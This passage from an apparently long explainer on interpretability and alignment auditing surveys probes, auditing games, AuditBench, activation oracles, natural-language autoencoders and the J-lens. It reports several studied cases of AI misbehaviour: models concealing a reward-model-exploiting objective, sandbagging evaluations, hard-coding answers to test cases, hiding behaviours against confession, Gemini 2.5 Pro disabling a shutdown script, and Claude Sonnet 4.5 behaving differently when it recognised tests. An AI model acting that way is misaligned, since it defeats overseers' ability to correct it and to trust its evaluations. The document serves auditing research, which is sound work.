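A network that did well on all five could be studied one module at a time. Poor results would be harder to interpret, because the groups might have been badly chosen. Someone who grouped the chip's transistors by how closely they track the brightness of the screen would probably get poor results, even though the chip has excellent modules.

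## Investigating one behaviour or one suspicion at a time

Someone who wants to know why a model makes a particular mistake can look for a possible cause, change it, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted. They do not need to know whether the whole network divides into modules.

In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Google's model Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script containing a function that takes two numbers, named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI agent renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", which leaves the calculation unchanged, the model made the mistake in only one of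 30 responses. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

An investigation like this costs one or two dollars and requires no access to the model's activations. But editing the prompt can't settle every question, such as whether a model behaved well in a test only because it recognised the test. To answer that, researchers have to look inside the model and decide where to look.

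### Choosing where to look

If the model has a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, researchers can search the labels by topic. Suppose one in 100,000 of the 34 million labels in Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder mentions regulation. A search for that topic would return about 340 labels, which would take 14 minutes to read, compared with 12 working years for the full set. However, the search misses every relevant feature whose label doesn't mention the topic, so an empty result is only weak evidence that the autoencoder has no relevant features.

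When researchers know exactly which property they are looking for, they can train a probe. They collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it, record the model's activations on both, and train a weighted sum of the activations to tell them apart. Take the activations (1.5, 0, 3) from the earlier example, and suppose that training has given the probe the weights 1, −2 and 0.5 and a constant of −2:

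score = (1 × 1.5) + (−2 × 0) + (0.5 × 3) − 2 = 1

A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this score into a 73% probability that the text has the property. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda called probes a "really simple, really boring technique" that works.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether it does by adding the probe's pattern to the activations, or subtracting it, and checking whether the output changes as expected. A probe may also have learned to detect something else that accompanied the property in its training texts.

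Researchers can also compare a model before and after further training, so that they have to explain only the difference, which can be much smaller than the model. For example, a common kind of adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,000 × 4,000 weights, the thin ones might measure 4,000 × 8 and 8 × 4,000, so 64,000 numbers determine the changes to 16 million weights. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Minder and others in which an AI agent compared activations before and after further training. The agent inferred the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model.

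A comparison can't explain what both versions have in common. If the original model already flattered its users, flattery won't show up in the difference.

### Games with a planted answer

To test these methods, researchers need cases where somebody knows the right answer. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team tries to find the flaw.

Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit the reward model, a second model that grades answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, and teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active.

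Four teams are a small sample, and none can play the game again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can replay it as often as researchers like. In one run, an agent used interpretability tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. Under realistic conditions, a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

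Anthropic's researchers judged that interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to winning the game. An outside auditor may not have access to that data. The researchers had also developed the agents on the same game, so the agents may do worse on other games.

It is easier to find a flaw that is known to exist than to decide whether one exists. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested the harder task with five models, two of which performed below their real ability on certain evaluations. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that might look suspicious. A team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell them apart, using transcripts, prompts and probes. They classified one model correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the two that underperformed. With another 80 person-hours and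 permission to train the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

The team's probes for deception correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, which reading transcripts had not done. But harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, also triggered the probes.

### Looking inside compared with asking

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of tests, with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and had training against confessing to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table shows the results for some of the tools:

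| Addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied fragments of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
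| A pattern for honesty, added to the model's activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs. Agents that had to use the same techniques without the helper model did no better than with ordinary chat, so much of the tools' advantage came from the helper model. Two-thirds of the agents that were able to make the model continue raw text never tried it.

How much the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. When models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confessing, agents' success rate was 46.9%, averaged across the five internal tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. When models had learned from example conversations and had the same milder training, the difference was less than one percentage point. On models with stronger training against confessing, the internal tools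 made agents slightly less successful.

One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism towards AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. For one model with this behaviour, agents that could only chat with it found the behaviour in one of 16 runs. Agents with a sparse autoencoder saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led them to ask about AI policy, and they found the behaviour in eight of 16 runs. With either of two tools that use only the model's outputs, agents found it in 15 of 16 runs.

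Relevant evidence did not always lead the agents to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The autoencoder found features for the input format of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The agents also pursued false leads, because the pattern for honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have.

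Questioning can succeed simply because a model gives itself away, so a fair test of internal tools has to control what its answers reveal. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, did this with 720 small models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input has ten attributes, and each model follows a hidden decision tree that uses between one and four of them. The researchers trained some of the models to explain their decisions correctly, some to give a false explanation based on other attributes, and some to give none. An AI system saw ten decisions by a model, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions:

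| Information besides the ten decisions | Model gives no explanation | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's answer when asked to explain | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Best gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing, which produces attribution graphs | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

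When the model explained itself correctly, asking it was the best method. Otherwise, the gradient method added about four or five percentage points, and the more elaborate tools added almost nothing. The predictor needs to know how much each attribute affects the decision, and gradients come close to measuring that. Whether an attribute belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in the best gradient method's scores, but about 2% or less of the variation in scores based on sparse autoencoders. Even the gradient method was right only 61% of the time on trees with four attributes.

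Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

(increase in the best possible accuracy) ≤ √(*I*/2)

Here *I* is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's decision, beyond what the model's earlier decisions and explanation provide. It is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If *I* is 0.02, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, *I* is zero and no tool can improve accuracy.

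Tests on planted behaviours may make internal tools look more effective than they are. A model trained to keep a word secret, for instance, may have features for that word active when nothing in the conversation relates to it, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. Gemma's mistake about the random numbers left no such clue, because an ordinary part of the prompt caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested three tools for examining a model's internals on thousands of behaviours that nobody had planted. The tools were a sparse autoencoder and two kinds of reader model, which describe activations in words. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and estimated whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.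 The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked the two as cause and effect. One reader model's outputs made this link explicit for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

In these tests, the predictor could not alter the model's activations, and the tests covered only behaviours whose causes researchers could confirm by editing a prompt. Internal tools may be more useful when editing a prompt cannot confirm the cause, but they are also harder to check in those cases.

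Results vary even among planted behaviours. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models and found that all three internal tools helped an auditor find racial bias, but one of them lowered the auditor's success at finding age bias by 0.21. A tool's good performance on one planted flaw is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

These studies suggest starting by questioning the model systematically. Investigators can still use internal tools to get ideas for questions, and gradient methods as a modest check on models whose explanations may be false.

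### From one explanation to a general rule

In *ExSum*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) measured how far a correct explanation of one output extends to others. They studied a network that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, and used Shapley values to measure how much each word contributed. In one sentence, "memorable" contributed 0.48 towards a positive verdict. This result alone does not show that words at least as positive as "memorable" always contribute this much.

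To check a conclusion like this, Zhou and colleagues turn it into a rule that predicts a range, here "words more positive than 'memorable' contribute between 0.48 and 1". They then measure three things:

- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies.
- Validity is the share of those words whose contributions fall within the predicted range.
- Sharpness is the chance that the contribution of a randomly chosen word would fall outside the range. A rule that allows almost any value is nearly always valid, but has low sharpness.

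| Rule | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words more positive than "memorable" contribute 0.48 to 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| The same words contribute −0.01 to 1 | 1.6% | 90.4% | 28.6% |
| Strongly negative adjectives contribute −1 to −0.06 | 3.2% | 91.6% | 83.5% |
| Nine rules together, on new sentences | 100% | 89.4% | 26.2% |

The rule drawn from "memorable" is wrong for about 97% of the words it covers. Zhou and colleagues had to widen its range to make it right 90% of the time, and by then it meant little more than that positive words rarely count against a positive verdict. The rule about negative adjectives is much better, but nobody could have known that from one sentence.

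Words such as "the" and "of" had contributions between −0.05 and 0.05 only 64% of the time, although it seemed very safe to assume that they would hardly affect the verdict.

The set of nine rules took about three hours to write and covers every word. Its validity is 89.4%, but its ranges are so wide that a randomly chosen contribution would fall inside them about 74% of the time. Looking at more examples without organising them did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues made a separate rule for each word in 30 sentences and got more than 500 rules, which often gave similar words very different ranges.

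Researchers could score conclusions about features in the same way. From the Dallas example, someone might conclude that suppressing the "Texas" features lowers the probability of "Austin" by a certain amount on any question about a Texan city. They would then have to report how many prompts the rule covers, how often it is right, and how much it rules out.

### How much a clean test leaves open

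An auditor may also investigate a suspicion, find no sign of the behaviour, and want to conclude that the model is safe. Suppose a model fails at a constant rate *p* and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 trials is (1 − *p*)^1,000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so at 95% confidence a perfect record still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%. In a billion uses, that would be three million failures. For large numbers of trials, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials:

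| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, so the true rate may be far lower or even zero. They hold only if the trials resemble real use. A thousand responses to one prompt are weak evidence about other prompts, and a model that can detect tests may behave differently outside them.

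A well-chosen suspicion makes testing much more efficient. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. If one user in 100,000 claims to be an Anthropic researcher, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of including such a user. An auditor who suspects favouritism towards AI companies can put the claim in every prompt and would probably notice the behaviour within minutes. In the *AuditBench* tests, agents got this idea after they made the model write the user's messages and the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic.

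If the auditor finds nothing in 1,000 such prompts, the 0.3% limit applies only to users who make that claim, not to other triggers nobody has thought of.

### Partial answers or a complete account

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to settle for answers to particular questions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks. The team was disappointed by progress in this work, including its own. It also found that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter today, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning.

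The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety and a measurable task that stands in for it, such as finding a planted goal or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail. In one case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction had priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

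In another of the team's examples, Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this recognition from its activations, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Looking inside the model let them discover that the perfect result was misleading, even without a complete account of how it works.

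In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding networks, a view he presents as his own. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields little information and may mislead the programmer about what is wrong. A debugger that shows the program's state as it runs can expose several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks this matters most when competing hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming.

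He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. Future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, so he wants knowledge that will carry over to them.

Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but he thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. They can write explanations of when features are active, replace the real activations with ones predicted from the explanations, and check whether the model still performs as well. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. As evidence of progress, he notes that a 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour needed more than two dozen attention heads, while recent explanations need about six much smaller components. But the recent explanations are for models trained to have few connections,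 so they do not show that existing models have become easier to explain.

One reader of Gao's post objected that a person cannot hold all the detail of an AI system in mind. The reader added that looking up the relevant details for each question is not enough, because a perfect answer also requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the system invalidates it. This is a strong objection to demanding certainty, since any unexamined interaction could matter, but a weaker one to the hope that more complete explanations will contain fewer mistakes.

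Another reader defended Gao by pointing out a limit of the pragmatic approach. If developers train a model until a probe no longer detects deception, they may teach it to hide deception from the probe. A fuller understanding of the mechanism might let them correct the cause of the deception instead.

Nanda's team and Gao disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda's team does not want ambitious work to stop and would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably works, while Gao values open-ended exploration and good feedback. They disagree mainly about how much of the field's effort should go into complete explanations. Tests with planted answers could help settle this, especially those in which the model gives false explanations, because Gao expects a view of the mechanism to be most useful there. In Zhong and colleagues' version of that test, accuracy was 75.5% with circuit tracing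 and 75.0% without any tool.

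## Questioning a model or description too large to read

People use encyclopedias without reading them from beginning to end, and they could perhaps use a huge description of a model in the same way. An AI assistant would search the description, and people would read only the passages that bear on their question. One reader of Gao's post doubted that looking up details in this way could replace holding a whole system in mind.

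In *Learning the prior* (2020), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to find such a description. He starts with a set of examples too large for anyone to study, such as billions of past events with known outcomes. A network trained on them could predict new events, but it might rely on patterns that hold only in the old data. Christiano would instead search for background material, called Z, that lets people make good predictions themselves. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*.

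### Huskies on snow and on grass

In Barnes's example, people who don't know the names of dog breeds have to label a set of new photographs. They have an older, labelled set in which every husky stands on snow, but some huskies in the new set stand on grass. A network trained on the older set could learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky, because this rule fits the old photographs as well as any description of the dog does.

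Imitative generalisation searches for the written instructions, z, with the highest score:

score of z = log(probability people give z in advance) + sum over all labelled examples of log(probability people using z give the right label)

The first term is the log prior and the second is the log likelihood. To see how they work together, suppose that the old set has 100 photographs, half of them of huskies. People using either of the first two rules below give each right label a probability of 90%. With the third rule, they give the label "husky" only 5% when it is right. In advance, people give the first and third rules a probability of one in a thousand, and the second one in a billion. With these invented numbers and logarithms to base 10, the scores are:

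| Instructions | Log prior | Log likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" | −3 | −4.6 | −7.6 |
| "A picture with a white lower half shows a husky" | −9 | −4.6 | −13.6 |
| "A husky is a tiny dog with short hair" | −3 | −67.3 | −70.3 |

The data rule out the third description, and people's common sense rules out the second. Common sense decides between descriptions only when they fit the data about equally well. If the rule about snow raised people's probabilities from 90% to 95%, it would overtake the first description after about 256 photographs.

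People then use the winning instructions to label a random sample of the new photographs, and a network learns to imitate their labels and labels the rest. The step from snow to grass therefore depends on human judgement, and the network only has to label photographs like those in the sample. This keeps the network's average performance close to that of the people, but Christiano agreed with a commenter that a network could still give a catastrophic answer too rarely for it to show up in training.

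### A long text or an annotated network

If z is a text, the search is difficult because there is no equivalent for words of the calculation used to train a network, which works out how a small change to each weight would affect the error. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. A text about dogs for a blind person would have to explain how to find edges by going through the picture pixel by pixel. Barnes finds it even less clear how anyone could write usable instructions about protein folding.

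Her alternative is a network with annotations, such as a note that unit 327 detects dog ears. People would run the network and read the notes on the active units. The notes need not explain how the unit detects ears, so a blind person could use this version too. The search would adjust the weights and the notes together.

The notes could be false. If the search labelled a snow detector "husky", the note would fit every old photograph. The prior is supposed to prevent this, because someone who saw that the "husky" unit depended on snow rather than ears, tail or fur would judge the notes implausible. To see that, people have to check the connections as well as the notes. Feature labels are notes of the same kind, and tests of automatic labelling suggest that many notes would be vague or incomplete.

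Either version would probably be too large for one person to read. In the original post, Christiano imagined a text that might be trillions of words long, which would take one person thousands of years to read. In a later comment, he wrote that he expected z to be about as large as the network's weights. The weights are already a compressed version of the data, and z has to help people predict as well as the network does.

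### Assistants, debate and interacting claims

Someone labelling one photograph needs only a small part of z, perhaps the passages on large, fluffy dogs. Christiano suggests two ways to find the relevant passages. In amplification, a person breaks a question into smaller ones and gives these to AI assistants. In debate, two AI systems assume that everything in z is true, argue about what to predict, and quote short passages to a human judge.

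Both methods require trust in whoever fetches the passages. Barnes notes that the assistant must be aligned, meaning it tries to do what its users want, and must have enough time and capacity to read z. If it leaves out a passage about a similar breed, its user cannot tell. Debate gives the opponent a reason to quote the missing passage, but this helps only if the opponent finds it and the judge can follow the argument.

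Fetching a few passages does not show how plausible z is as a whole, which the score also requires. One commenter on Barnes's post objected that nobody can work this out piece by piece, because the claims in z may interact in arbitrarily complicated ways. For example, z might contain these three claims:

- Huskies are heavier than collies.
- Collies are heavier than salukis.
- Salukis are heavier than huskies.

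Any two of the three claims can be true together, but all three cannot, so an assistant that checked every pair would miss the contradiction. Multiplying the claims' probabilities doesn't reliably give the chance that all of them are true either, because the claims may depend on each other. A thousand independent claims, each 99% likely, have only a 0.004% chance of all being true, but if they all followed from one fact, the chance would be 99%.

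Barnes replied that AI assistants could help people, and that people would only have to judge whether a change to z makes it more or less plausible, without calculating the prior. She was unsure how serious the obstacle would be in practice. Her reply works well for changes with local effects, such as correcting the coat colour of one breed. It works less well for a change that affects thousands of other claims, because the person comparing the two versions would again have to consider how those claims fit together.

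Barnes also compares imitative generalisation with an earlier proposal, Microscope AI. In her paraphrase, researchers would train a network, examine what it has learned and use that knowledge to help people with a task, without using the network itself. They would not have to deploy anything like an agent, and they could inspect every concept before relying on it. As a partial example, she cites OpenAI Microscope, a collection of visualisations of the units in several image networks. The team that built it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart.

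Microscope AI extracts an understandable description from a trained network, while imitative generalisation searches for such a description directly. Both fail if no such description exists, and finding one can be hard even for a small network, as ARC's unexplained network with 432 parameters shows. Barnes calls imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

### Activation oracles

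Several working tools have the narrower aim of local explanation, describing in words what a model is representing while it processes one input. An activation oracle, for example, is a reader model that takes activations and a question about them, and answers in ordinary language.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four language models, starting each from a copy of the model it would read. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each token of interest, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add the activations that the studied model computed for that token. They trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

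- Questions about the instructions that a model had received, such as what tone it should adopt.
- Yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification tasks.
- Predictions of up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that supplied the activations. This kind needs no human labels, so researchers can generate as much of it as they like.

The training is cheap. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it took 10 hours on one specialised chip.

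Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models given further training that the oracles had never seen. Some models hinted at a secret word without saying it, and others followed a coded instruction and kept it secret. A third group had learned facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food. For these models, the oracle had to state a fact about a person when the model's input contained only that person's name.

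| Task | Activation oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name the secret word | 21% | 4% (best earlier internal tool) |
| State the secret instruction | 59% | 52% (best earlier internal tool) |
| State a fact about an invented person (open models) | About 14% | About 5% (same reader without training) |

On the last task, an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. In another test, the oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after further training. It identified the subject of that training about as well as an existing method that needed roughly 100 trial runs to tune.

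These results are good for a tool that answers a single question without special preparation, but the oracle still gets the secret word wrong four times out of five. It has not learned to express uncertainty, so it often answers when it is only guessing. It matched or beat the best method of questioning the model from the outside on two of three secret-keeping tasks, but did worse on the third. Karvonen and colleagues also found that simple prompting worked well for detecting made-up statements, so an oracle may be unnecessary for that task.

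*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes several improvements, including activations from more layers and tokens, better example conversations, and text that the studied model wrote. It predicts that the largest gains will come from improving the training task that needs no labels.

### Natural-language autoencoders

An oracle's training covers mostly questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this limit by training two models to pass a message:

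1. The verbaliser receives the activations from one layer at one token and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activations.
3. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared difference between the original activations and the reconstruction.

Untrained verbalisers write nonsense, so the researchers first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to the token. They measure the result by the share of variance explained:

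share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

The summaries alone give a share of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the earlier style helps keep the descriptions readable.

The descriptions also became more informative on five tests with known answers, although some gains were small. On a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose from 83% to 86%. In an auditing game with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool found the root cause more often than agents with other tools. They could succeed without the model's training data, which had been very important in the earlier game.

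Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the verbaliser to look for signs that a model recognised a test without mentioning it. The verbaliser described the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript, and a language model judged whether any description showed such recognition. Two people checked 186 judgements and agreed with 97% of them. The method flagged tests more often than real use, and flagged tests less often after researchers had made them more realistic. It also flagged two of 50 transcripts of programmers' ordinary work. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a false alarm rate of even one in a thousand descriptions would lead to about 5% of transcripts being flagged.

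Researchers may not need to train a new autoencoder for each version of a language model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reused autoencoders on lightly retrained versions of four models. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest of the four.

Descriptions can also be wrong in detail. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such false claims at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce it. Claims about the general topic were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true. These findings concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. It is much harder to measure how often the verbaliser is wrong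 about the model's own processing.

### The J-lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool that lists single words instead of writing descriptions. For each layer, it estimates which words the current activations make the model more likely to write, now or later in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and a companion post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), present the method.

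A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers calculated these tables for 1,000 texts and averaged them, so the result reflects a general tendency to produce a word rather than the word's use in one text. The method does not use a reader model.

Suppose that a layer has only two activations, 2 and 1. On average, raising the first by one unit raises the later score of "orange" by 0.5, and raising the second raises it by 0.1. For "bicycle", the effects are −0.3 and 0.4. Leaving out a rescaling step, the J-lens gives these scores:

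- orange: (0.5 × 2) + (0.1 × 1) = 1.1
- bicycle: (−0.3 × 2) + (0.4 × 1) = −0.2

It does this for every token in the vocabulary and puts the highest scores first.

The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top word at several layers was "orange". When the model had to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. None of these words appeared in its output.

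To test whether such words affect what the model reports, the researchers asked it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

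The researchers also divided the model's representation of each concept into a part made of a few J-lens patterns and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The J-lens therefore seems to find the part of a representation that the model can readily put into words. Most of the activations lie outside this part, so someone who reads only the J-lens will miss any processing that the model cannot easily report.

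The basic lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the method, finds that the effects in the average are concentrated between nearby tokens and at a few particular positions. It proposes using only the strongest effects and treating the rest as noise.

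The J-lens can produce far more text than the model writes. The researchers read it at 25 layers, so taking only the top word at each layer gives 2,500 words for a 100-token reply. Taking the top ten would give 25,000 words, which take about an hour and three quarters to read. Natural-language autoencoders have the same problem. One published description of a single token is about 200 words long, and at that length the same reply would need 20,000 words. Researchers therefore have to sample tokens, search for chosen words or get another language model to read the output, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their 50 tokens.

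### Telling a reading from a guess

Activations often contain enough information to recover the surrounding text, so a reader model's answer to a question can come from that text and reveal nothing about how the studied model works. Asked whether a film review is positive, for example, the reader might reconstruct the words "a wonderful film" and classify the review from them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* warns that this makes such readers, called activation oracles, hard to evaluate.

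A simple control is to give the text to an ordinary language model and ask it the same question. If it does equally well, the result doesn't show that the reader found anything beyond the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full text would probably score highly on all five of their tests. They used the tests to compare stages of training, not to show that the autoencoder was needed.

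A better test is to ask for information that the text doesn't contain. The questions about invented people do this, since the input was only "My name is" and a name. The oracles were trained to interpret the original models, which didn't contain these facts. Their 14% is low, but the improvement over 5% suggests they got some information from the activations. The retrained models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people, so asking them directly would have worked much better.

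*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a control for less artificial cases. One test uses English essays by speakers of nine native languages, and the task is to identify each writer's native language. The researchers asked the studied model this question in 32 wordings, giving it either the essay or the verbaliser's descriptions of four to eight places in the essay. If the descriptions lead to better answers than the essay does, the activations contain something that the model does not report when asked. Using many wordings makes it less likely that the model failed only because a question was badly phrased.

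Another approach is to change only the activations, much as researchers shuffled the weights in the tests of weight reading. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), which studies concepts that take several tokens to write, swaps the activations, keeps the list of possible answers fixed, and checks whether the ranking changes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added and subtracted activations to form analogies in the style of "Paris − France + Italy". The descriptions mostly named the target of the analogy and rarely the subtracted word. This is good evidence that the descriptions came from reading the activations, because no single text produced those activations.

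A description can be specific enough to reconstruct an activation accurately without explaining it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Chalnev concluded that this mostly confirmed that the cycle was working, not that the descriptions were good. Simple probes also classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. The title of another critique, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), makes the same distinction.

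The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code, since training rewards them only for agreeing with each other. For example, the false claim "this text mentions a king" might come to mean that the text is about law. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so they found little evidence of a code.

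But these changes would leave a false claim about a king in place, so the tests can detect a code in the wording but not one in the content. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested for codes in the content, using artificial data for which every right answer was known. Pairs of models trained together consistently came to make false statements that the reconstruction depended on, and two natural changes to the training did not prevent this. The paper also examined a publicly released autoencoder for a real language model. Its descriptions allowed much better reconstruction than chance, but apparently because they conveyed the gist, which does not show that each claim in them is true.

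Deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets can help a little in judging which claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any particular claim was true.

They also edited descriptions to test whether the model's behaviour changed as predicted. When Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related changes, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. This is only moderate evidence, because adding a pattern for "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" in any context.

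A second experiment avoided that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference in activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to its activations. Since the edit did not involve the word "odd", it probably changed the model's answer by changing how the model represented the reward.

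A correct reading may still do little to help predict what a model will do, as in the tests on unplanted behaviours by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing these by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the user's native language were Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which confirmed the cause without relying on the verbaliser.

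## Building a more readable model, or studying how it was trained

Researchers use sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and reader models to describe networks that were not designed to be readable. Developers could instead train a network whose calculations are easier to describe.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make a model more readable by removing most of its connections. In an ordinary (dense) network, each unit connects to thousands of others. In a weight-sparse network, nearly all the weights are zero, and a connection with zero weight has no effect, so it needs no explanation.

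### How most weights stay at zero

The procedure adds little to ordinary training:

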